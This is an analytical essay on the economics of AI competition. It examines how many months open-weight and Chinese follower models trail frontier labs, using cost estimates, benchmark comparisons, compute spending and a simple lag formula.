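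DeepSeek as a whole had spent far more. Amodei cites reports that it owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at a cost of about $1 billion. He guessed that the major American labs had only two to three times as many. If the reports are right, those chips together could have finished V3's final run in a little over two days.

### Two readings of the DeepSeek case

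According to Amodei, DeepSeek had produced a model close to American models 7 to 10 months older, for a good deal less money. He argued that this was normal because costs had been falling about fourfold a year, so matching a year-old model should cost a third to a quarter as much as the original. He also judged V3 to be worse than the American models, by a gap equivalent to about a factor of two in training cost, so one eighth of the original cost would be on trend.

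Eight times V3's $5.58 million is about $45 million. Amodei says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", so V3 was roughly on trend by his reckoning. But the factor of two he allows for V3 being a weaker model is his own judgement, and he runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, V3 scores 133 and the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 129. If V3 was as good as the American models and Sonnet cost $30 million, a model on trend would have cost $7.5 million to $10 million. V3 then looks somewhat cheaper than expected, but not by enough to count as a break from the trend.

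The timing in Amodei's summary is better supported. SemiAnalysis scores V3 at 94.1 and GPT-4o at 95.5 on a composite of benchmarks, and treats the two as matched. GPT-4o first came out in May 2024, a little over seven months before V3.

The opposing view is that DeepSeek showed developers could reach the frontier on much smaller budgets, and a version of that view was still current in 2026. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) goes further and says open models have caught up on capability and price.

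Amodei's argument that V3 was no breakthrough doesn't really refute this reading. If ordinary progress makes it possible to train a nearly leading model in a $6 million run, smaller companies can enter without a breakthrough. R1 also came only about four months after OpenAI's preview of o1.

Amodei accepted that several companies could build good reasoning models at the time, but he expected this to end soon. Labs were still spending little on reinforcement learning, so $1 million could bring large gains, and he thought other companies would be unable to keep up as the leaders scaled up. Nearly two years later, at least half a dozen companies outside the leading group were still releasing strong reasoning models, so his forecast was wrong, or at least early. But none of those companies had taken the overall lead, and how wrong he was depends largely on whether a model several months behind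 the leaders counts as competition.

### Training runs since DeepSeek

Epoch AI estimates that some later followers used little training compute. The scores come from its capabilities index, on which GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about 8 points.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 142 |
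| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 150 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 148 |

The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as Grok 4 after six and a half months, with little more than a hundredth of the compute. However, Grok 4 was unusually wasteful, and Epoch AI calls its own compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. At the earlier example's $2 per chip-hour, K2.5's final run would cost $8 million to $21 million and V3's $5 million to $12 million, depending on utilisation. The cost of a follower's final run therefore less than doubled in the 13 months from V3 to K2.5, while the score rose by 15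 points.

Training compute estimates are scarce for later models. Epoch AI's list has none for Z.ai's GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, all from the first half of 2026.

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Analysts quoted by Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. Training cost depends on the number of active parameters, so the total is a poor guide to it. In Amazon's Ergo, for example, 55 billion of 1.1 trillion parameters, or 5%, are active. If K3 has the same share and Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the run took about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $35 million to $93 million. Both assumptions are guesses, but they suggest that a follower's final training run may now cost tens of millions of dollars.

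Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the Moonshot model as a further trained version of K3, so Moonshot apparently did not have to repeat the pretraining. It beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In mid-November, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max, which the company says rivals the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it was not releasing the weights.

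### How many months behind

Claims like Alibaba's need checking, because developers choose which tests to report. The most recent independent measurement of the lag is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by Raschka (2026), who writes about language models. For each major open-weight release, Raschka looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index.

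| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The count for K3.1 Pro starts when Moonshot published the weights. Measured from the launch 12 days earlier, the lag is only 52 days.

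Epoch AI found a longer lag, averaging four months between January and late May 2026. One reason is that Raschka's table records each follower's lag on the day its model is released, when the lag is smallest. A released model doesn't improve, so its lag grows daily until a better open model replaces it. By December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. A follower that releases a model every 100 days, each one 64 days behind at release, is on average 114 days behind, or nearly four months. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in the period, which is the better measure for a customer who wants to know how far behind the best open model usually is.

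Epoch AI is also lenient about what counts as catching up. Scores are uncertain, so it treats an open model as equal to an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the average lag is six months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own, more favourable tests, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

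Much of the disagreement comes from tests whose questions are not public.

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (programming) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

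GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek's model by 7 points on the public programming test and by 34 on the private one. Tuning for public tests may explain part of this difference. Another possible explanation is that the private tests are harder, whereas models already score above 90% on the science and mathematics tests, so a better model cannot score much higher. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

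On hacking skills, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by the UK institute and its US counterpart, found Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models, at a time when some analysts were describing the gap in weeks.

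The best followers therefore trail by roughly two to four months on general, mostly public tests, and by roughly six to ten months on new or private problems. All of these figures may understate the gap between the labs themselves, since leaders don't always release their best models.

### Whether the lag is changing

The evidence is mixed on whether the gap is narrowing. Epoch AI's average gap rose from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in the first five months of 2026. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025. However, AISI found that the gap in hacking skills had narrowed from the 6–10 months seen through most of 2025. By Raschka's count, K3.1 Pro also came closer to the frontier than R1 had.

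Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, fitted trends to METR's data on the length of tasks AI models can complete. It found that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, but that their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year.

Such extrapolations have a poor record. Dborin, in *Prediction*, plotted the gap between open and closed models and forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026. On that day Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index with 368 points, and K3.1 Pro, the best open model, had 337. Forecasts that the gap will widen are no more reliable. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export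 controls, problems with chips and a crackdown on distillation. CAISI had already put them about eight months behind in spring.

On the simplest reading of these figures, followers trail the leaders by a roughly steady lag, which shrinks when a strong follower model comes out and grows again when the leaders respond with new models. Followers have to improve as fast as the leaders just to keep the lag steady.

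### A tenfold gap in computing

The followers have kept this pace with much less computing power. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI had spent even more. The companies' figures for parts of the year, scaled up to twelve months, show a similar gap, with about $620 million for the two Chinese companies combined and $6.8 billion for Anthropic.

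Epoch AI thinks greater efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold gap, because leaders can use most of the same improvements. It doesn't rule out another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. But the reasoning breakthrough came from OpenAI, one of the richest labs, and Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced it within about two weeks of the announcement. If the rumour is true, a rich lab copied the idea much faster than DeepSeek did.

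If the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, a tenfold gap should by itself put a follower about a year behind. Most measured lags are shorter. Distillation may explain much of the difference, and tuning for public tests may explain some of it. The gap in total spending may also exaggerate the follower's disadvantage, because Anthropic's spending includes serving many more customers and finding methods that a follower can copy.

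Epoch AI thinks, with little confidence, that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese labs had not changed much by early 2026, and that this is why the lag hadn't either. It thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. American companies are building data centers with millions of chips, while export controls and weak domestic chip production hold the Chinese labs back. Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad could offset part of that disadvantage. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

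The leaders will probably be able to keep outspending the followers, judging by revenue. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports these annualized AI-related revenues for autumn 2026.

| Company | Annualised AI revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1.0 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1.0 billion |
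| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The six Chinese companies together earn about $11 billion a year, and Anthropic spent nearly that much on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), by Nathan Lambert, therefore treats the long-run race between open and closed models as more about economics than ability.

The followers may not need to win that race to stay in business. CAISI compared the cost of using DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found with similar performance and price. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. A follower can therefore compete on price, but its competitors include the leaders' small models as well as other followers.

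### Who the followers are

Several of the strongest followers are large companies with other businesses. Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for AI research out of their other profits, and one of the models that K3.1 Pro overtook came from the phone maker Xiaomi. Amazon and Meta are among the richest companies in the world, so they hardly needed training costs to fall before they could enter.

Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek are better evidence that new companies can enter the field. They have no older business on the scale of Alibaba's, and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in December 2026. But none of them is small. Z.ai and MiniMax each spent well over $100 million on research compute in less than a year, and DeepSeek reportedly had $1 billion of chips before most people had heard of it. CAISI (2025) noted in its evaluation of an earlier Kimi model that a growing number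 of Chinese companies were reaching the domestic frontier, so DeepSeek was not the only one.

These companies may also have had help that other entrants can't count on, which would explain part of their success. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November argues that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that state policy and capital support the spread of Chinese open-weight models. The committee's members want restrictions on Chinese AI, so they have a reason to stress both points. If they are right about extraction, the followers depend on the companies they are trying to catch up with.

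The same report concluded that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete with the Chinese ones on price and performance. Amazon released Ergo's weights eleven days later, but Ergo was still about three months further behind the frontier than K3.1 Pro.

Truly small developers exist outside China, but they are harder to find near the top. In January 2026 the American start-up Arcee AI began releasing Trinity Large, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Raschka (2026) mentions in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* not having noticed the company before. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and code. Lambert writes in Interconnects that closed models have only four substantial providers and that far more developers offer open models, but that users concentrate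 on a few of the open ones. At the end of 2026, the best American open model came from Amazon.

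## Whether cheaper compute lets more developers in

The best followers have stayed a few months behind the leaders for years. Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model that helps to explain why. A developer invests i dollars and gets a compute budget of b operations, which produces a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Here f_h stands for chip price-performance and f_a for algorithmic efficiency. The curve p = f_a(f_h(i)) relates performance, p, to dollars invested, i, and it shifts as chips and algorithms improve. The access effect and the performance effect both describe this shift, so when chips get cheaper for everyone, existing levels of performance cost less and the leaders necessarily also get more performance for the same money.

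Performance here means something researchers measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts unseen text. A capability is something the model can do, such as solving a coding problem. Performance rises smoothly, but a capability can appear quite suddenly once performance passes a threshold.

### Three developers and one capability

Pilz and colleagues follow three kinds of developer through time. Large compute investors try to advance the frontier. Secondary developers spend a lot but don't try to lead. The third kind, which includes individuals and academic groups, can spend very little. At the start, none can train a model with a certain "Capability X".

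The paper's diagrams have no numbers, so this example uses the growth rates given earlier. Suppose a model with Capability X initially costs $200 million to train. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year and algorithms sixfold, the cost falls about ninefold a year.

| Developer | Constant training budget | Time until it can afford Capability X |
|---|---|---|
| Large compute investor | $100 million | 4 months |
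| Secondary developer | $10 million | 16 months |
| Individual | $10,000 | 4.5 years |

By the time the individual can afford Capability X, the large investor's $100 million buys a training run 10,000 times as large as Capability X requires. Almost anyone can then have the capability, but the ranking of developers has not changed.

These times may be too short. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2022 claim by the company Mosaic that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of what the original had cost two years earlier, a fall of only about threefold a year.

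In this example, only the large investor has Capability X for a year, so it faces little competition in any product that depends on the capability. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller companies to specialise in response. They mention language models that did much worse than GPT-4 on general tests but better in niches such as finance.

The basic model assumes that developers have constant budgets, all get the same improvements, and use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption later in the paper. Leading developers benefit from their rising budgets and from secret methods, while open-weight models help the other developers.

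### How far behind a smaller budget leaves a follower

When leaders' budgets can grow, the model gives a formula for the lag. Suppose the leaders spend S on a training run today and a follower spends B. If both pay the same prices and use the same methods, the follower gets a fraction B/S of the leaders' effective compute (the number of operations adjusted for the efficiency of the methods).

The leaders' effective compute grows with their spending, with chip price-performance and with algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI puts growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year and in price-performance at 1.49-fold. With the sixfold estimate for algorithms, the total is

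3.5 × 1.49 × 6 ≈ 31.3-fold a year

So L years ago, the leaders had 31.3^L times less effective compute than they have now. The follower can match the model they trained then if B/S = 1/31.3^L, which makes its lag

L = ln(S/B) ÷ ln(31.3)

A follower with a tenth of the leaders' budget is about 8 months behind, and one with a hundredth is 16 months behind. In the example with constant budgets, the developer with a tenth of the money was a year behind. The lag is shorter here because the leaders' budgets are growing. Eight months ago they spent 43% of what they spend now, so their models from that time are easier to match.

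The price of compute doesn't appear in the formula for the lag because it affects both sides equally and cancels out, as it does in Tullock's contest. Cheaper chips can therefore change the lag only by changing how fast the frontier moves or how much each side spends.

The effect on speed is small. If chips stopped getting cheaper, the follower with a tenth of the budget would be 9 months behind instead of 8. Saving that month doesn't bring the follower closer in capability. In the formula that Ho and colleagues use, capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so a tenfold gap in compute always means the same gap in capability. The lag is shorter with cheaper chips because the frontier advances through that gap in less time.

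Spending matters more. If the follower's dollar budget stays constant while the leaders' budgets grow 3.5-fold a year, its lag grows by ln(3.5)/ln(31.3) years, or 4.4 months, every year. A follower that is 8 months behind today will be about 12 months behind next year and 17 months behind the year after. Its models still improve quickly, because the same money buys nine times as much effective compute each year. To stay 8 months behind, a follower that spends $14 million today has to spend $49 million next year and about $170 million the year after.

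### What happens when the price of chips halves

Suppose chip prices suddenly halve, on top of the usual trend. The follower has a tenth of the leaders' budget and sticks to its planned spending, which grows as fast as theirs. It can now buy twice as much compute, while the models it is trying to match were trained on chips bought at the old price. Its lag therefore falls by ln(2)/ln(31.3) years, or 2.4 months, to 5.6 months.

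But the leaders also start buying at the new price. After 5.6 months, the follower has matched everything they trained before the cut, and the next models it has to match come from the leaders' larger runs on cheaper compute. Until it matches one of those, its lag grows by a day every day. The lag's eventual length depends on how the leaders respond. The table uses the three formulas for a model's value from the single-lab analysis.

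| Leaders' response to the lower price | Lag just after the cut | Lag in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Double their spending (power formula, b = 0.5) | 5.6 months | 10.4 months |
| Spend the same dollars (logarithmic formula, or Tullock's contest) | 5.6 months | 8.0 months |
| Cut spending by 21% (saturating formula, g = 0.5) | 5.6 months | 7.2 months |
| Buy the same compute and keep the whole saving | 5.6 months | 5.6 months |

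If Amodei is right that labs spend "more, not less", cheaper chips eventually leave the follower further behind unless it also spends more. Someone who looked only at the first few months would conclude the opposite, which may be one reason people disagree about how cheap compute affects competition.

A price cut that reaches only some developers has a more lasting effect. If Nvidia halved its prices, a developer that uses Nvidia's chips would gain 2.4 months on Google, which designs its own, and would keep that gain as long as Google didn't increase its spending. An outside lab that pays a quarter more than Google for TPUs loses a little over three weeks, a modest handicap for a lab already several months behind.

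### Other growth rates

All three rates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a range of 1.8 to 5.3 for existing estimates of algorithmic progress, while MIRI's estimate is 60. Leaders' spending could also be growing faster or slower than assumed. The table changes one rate at a time.

| Yearly growth | Lag with a tenth of the budget | Lag with a hundredth | Extra lag per year on a constant budget |
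|---|---|---|---|
| Rates used above | 8.0 months | 16 months | 4.4 months |
| Algorithms 1.8-fold | 12.3 months | 25 months | 6.7 months |
| Algorithms 3-fold | 10.0 months | 20 months | 5.5 months |
| Algorithms 10-fold | 7.0 months | 14 months | 3.8 months |
| Algorithms 60-fold | 4.8 months | 10 months | 2.6 months |
| Leaders' spending 2.6-fold | 8.8 months | 18 months | 3.6 months |
| Leaders' spending 4-fold | 7.7 months | 15 months | 4.7 months |
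| Leaders' spending constant | 12.6 months | 25 months | None |

The 2.6-fold rate is roughly the upper limit on growth in the cost of Anthropic's typical final run since early 2025. The 4-fold rate is the growth in the company's total compute spending, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Choosing between them changes the lag by only about a month. The rate of algorithmic progress affects the lag much more, and it is the least certain of the three rates.

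If leaders stop raising their budgets, the frontier moves more slowly, so a given budget gap produces a longer lag. But a follower with a constant budget then stops falling further behind, which matters more to a small company than the lag on any one date.

### Comparing the formula with observed lags

Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, about 11 times what Z.ai would have spent over the full year at its first-half rate. For an 11-fold gap, the formula gives a lag of 8.4 months. Measured lags are roughly two to four months on general, mostly public tests and six to ten months on new or private problems, so the formula fits the second group better.

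Comparing countries gives a similar result. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reports that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That sevenfold gap corresponds to a lag of 7 months, close to CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek's model was about 8 months behind. The agreement is partly luck, since many American chips serve customers and Chinese labs also rent chips abroad.

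The highest score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so an 8-month gap equals about 9 points. The gap between open and closed models averages 8 points, according to Mozilla, though it had narrowed to 5 points by September 1, 2026.

The lags on public tests are shorter than the formula predicts. Under the formula, a follower three months behind would need 42% of the leaders' budget, which is hard to believe of Moonshot, which earns about 1/65 as much as Anthropic. Distillation could explain the difference. If it cut the compute needed by a factor of four, a follower with a tenth of the leaders' budget would be 3.2 months behind instead of 8. Tuning models for public tests could also explain it.

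Money also doesn't fully explain how far a developer trails the leaders. On December 3, 2026, Raschka put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed model and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The formula would put Amazon's budget at about a fifth of the leaders' and Moonshot's at about two fifths. Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, so it either chose to spend little on Ergo or spent its money less effectively.

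The formula also assumes that progress is smooth and that a follower can use new methods at once. But leaders release models in steps, and a follower needs time to copy a new method. The formula gives a lag of zero for a follower that spends as much as the leaders, which is too low if the follower depends on their ideas.

### What the lead is worth

An eight-month lead can be very valuable or worth almost nothing, depending on how much customers gain from a better model. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of performance ceiling. One is a technical ceiling, which a model reaches when it has learned everything its training data can teach it about a task. The study they cite found such a ceiling only in a simplified experiment and concluded that most AI applications were still far from it.

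Practical ceilings are more common. A device that has to recognise a fixed list of voice commands gains nothing from a model that also understands rare words. When leaders reach a ceiling like this, followers can catch up.

Returns that diminish fast enough can have a similar effect without a hard ceiling. Suppose the leader has 100 units of effective compute and the follower has 10. Under the saturating formula with g = 0.5, the leader's model achieves 90% of the maximum possible value and the follower's achieves 68%. If both then get 100 times as much effective compute, they reach 99% and 97%. The lag in months stays the same, but the difference in value shrinks from 22 percentage points to 2. Under the logarithmic formula, the difference stays constant, and under the power formula it grows.

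SemiAnalysis suggested in August 2026 that models may be almost as good as some profitable work requires. It judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, but wrote that nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. If followers' models are good enough for these tasks, the leaders will struggle to keep their prices up. But Anthropic earned about six times as much that autumn as the six large Chinese developers combined, so many customers either wanted a better model or had other reasons to stay.

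Pilz and colleagues suggest what some of those reasons could be. A leader can build its model into products that people already use, as Google did with its search engine and office software, which makes switching a nuisance. It can also use its early profits to grow large enough to undercut smaller rivals or shut them out. Pilz and colleagues call these winner-take-all effects.

Unequal access to improvements lengthens followers' lag. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Each month that leaders keep their methods secret adds about half a month to followers' lag. Six months of secrecy would leave followers with algorithms that are 2.4 times less efficient, adding about three months. According to IT之家, McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently than other developers, though it can't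 see their data.

Published methods can also favour the leaders, because some save more in larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a technique cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. If the benefit grows evenly between those sizes, a developer with a tenth of the larger run's compute gets a factor of about 3.1 instead of 4. That would lengthen its lag by up to a month, and several such techniques would lengthen it further.

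### Counting the entrants

Whether cheaper compute lets more developers in also depends on how entry is defined. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will reach each of two kinds of training compute threshold. One is a fixed amount, such as the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act. The other is a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, so it rises as the frontier advances.

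To make the forecasts, they projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They then assigned part of it to training and divided that part among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table shows their median forecasts. The third row shows the increase in the total from each year to the next, so that it can be compared with the figures for the moving standard, which cover only new models.

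| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10^25 FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| New above 10^26 FLOP that year | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| New within a tenth of the largest run that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The number of new models a year grows almost fivefold from 2025 to 2028 by the fixed standard but hardly changes by the moving standard. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% range of 6 to 29 models for the moving standard in 2026.

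The bottom row is flat mostly because of Kumar and Manning's assumptions. For all four years, they used the same range for the largest run's share of training compute and the same rule for dividing compute between large and small models, so the number of models near the frontier could hardly change. If cheaper chips changed how concentrated the industry is, the forecast wouldn't show it.

Historical data are better evidence. In the database that Kumar and Manning used, the total number of models above 10^23 FLOP rose from 2 in 2020 to 54 in 2023. A wider count by Epoch AI includes more than 40 released in 2023 alone. The number of new models each year that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run showed no clear trend over the same four years, at 7, 19, 16 and 11.

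The largest run's share of the year's training compute also limits how many developers could do a run of that size. At most two could if the share is 50%, and at most twenty if it is 5%. The share was 46% in 2020, 15% in 2022, 37% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to reach the largest scale, and the 2024 figure is consistent with that, but the share varies too much from year to year to establish a trend.

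Epoch AI's forecast from a month later shows the same contrast. In its middle scenario, more than 200 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, while only 11 a year come within a tenth of the largest run. In its other scenarios, the latter number runs from 3 to 56. Uncertainty about chip efficiency barely affected the totals, because uncertainty about investment was much greater. But Epoch AI did not let investment respond to chip prices, so its forecast can't show whether cheaper chips make leaders spend more.

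### Models and developers

Both forecasts count models, and one developer can release many. A list by Epoch AI, running to about mid-2025, includes 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Twelve developers made these models, and 19 of the models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The largest training run on the list is xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Only five developers have a model with at least a tenth of that compute: xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, though Meta's was still in training. Eight models have no numerical compute estimate, but all are from OpenAI or Google, which are already counted.

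Neither standard includes some of the most successful followers. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 each took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, even though K2.5 scored about as well as Grok 4. Counting developers by training compute therefore misses those that catch up through better methods or distillation. McCandlish made a similar point about regulation, saying that relying on a 10^26 FLOP threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

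An invented example shows how the same fall in costs can produce opposite answers about whether more developers can enter. Suppose four leading labs can each spend $140 million on a training run, and the number of developers that can afford a run triples each time its cost falls tenfold. Then 12 developers can spend at least $14 million, and 36 can spend at least $1.4 million. The leaders then raise their spending 3.5-fold a year while everyone else's budget stays constant.

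| Years from now | Developers able to match today's frontier | The same, if chips stop getting cheaper | Developers able to spend a tenth of the leaders' current budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 32 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 92 | 52 | 4 |

After three years, 92 developers can train a model as good as today's best, but only the original four are near the new frontier. Cheaper chips account for 40 of the 92. They don't add anyone to the last column, because in this example the price of chips doesn't affect the leaders' or the followers' budgets. If the followers' budgets also grew 3.5-fold a year, the count in the last column would stay at 12.

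The moving standard matters most to a company that wants to sell the best model, or to an authority worried about competition among the leaders. The fixed standard is more useful for assessing dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design a biological weapon, because a model that has one doesn't become harmless when a better model appears. Pilz and colleagues expect such capabilities to appear first in the leaders' models and then spread. They suggest building defences before that happens, possibly with the leaders' models, but warn that attackers may keep the advantage in fields such as biotechnology.

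At the rates used here, a developer with a constant budget of $1.4 million could match today's $140 million model after about 25 months. If chips stopped getting cheaper, it would need about 31 months. Better algorithms also weaken any limit on the number of operations. backslashN describes a proposal called Plan A, in which developers could safely publish their algorithms because authorities would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. But if algorithms improve sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 FLOP in about 15 months, regardless of chip prices.
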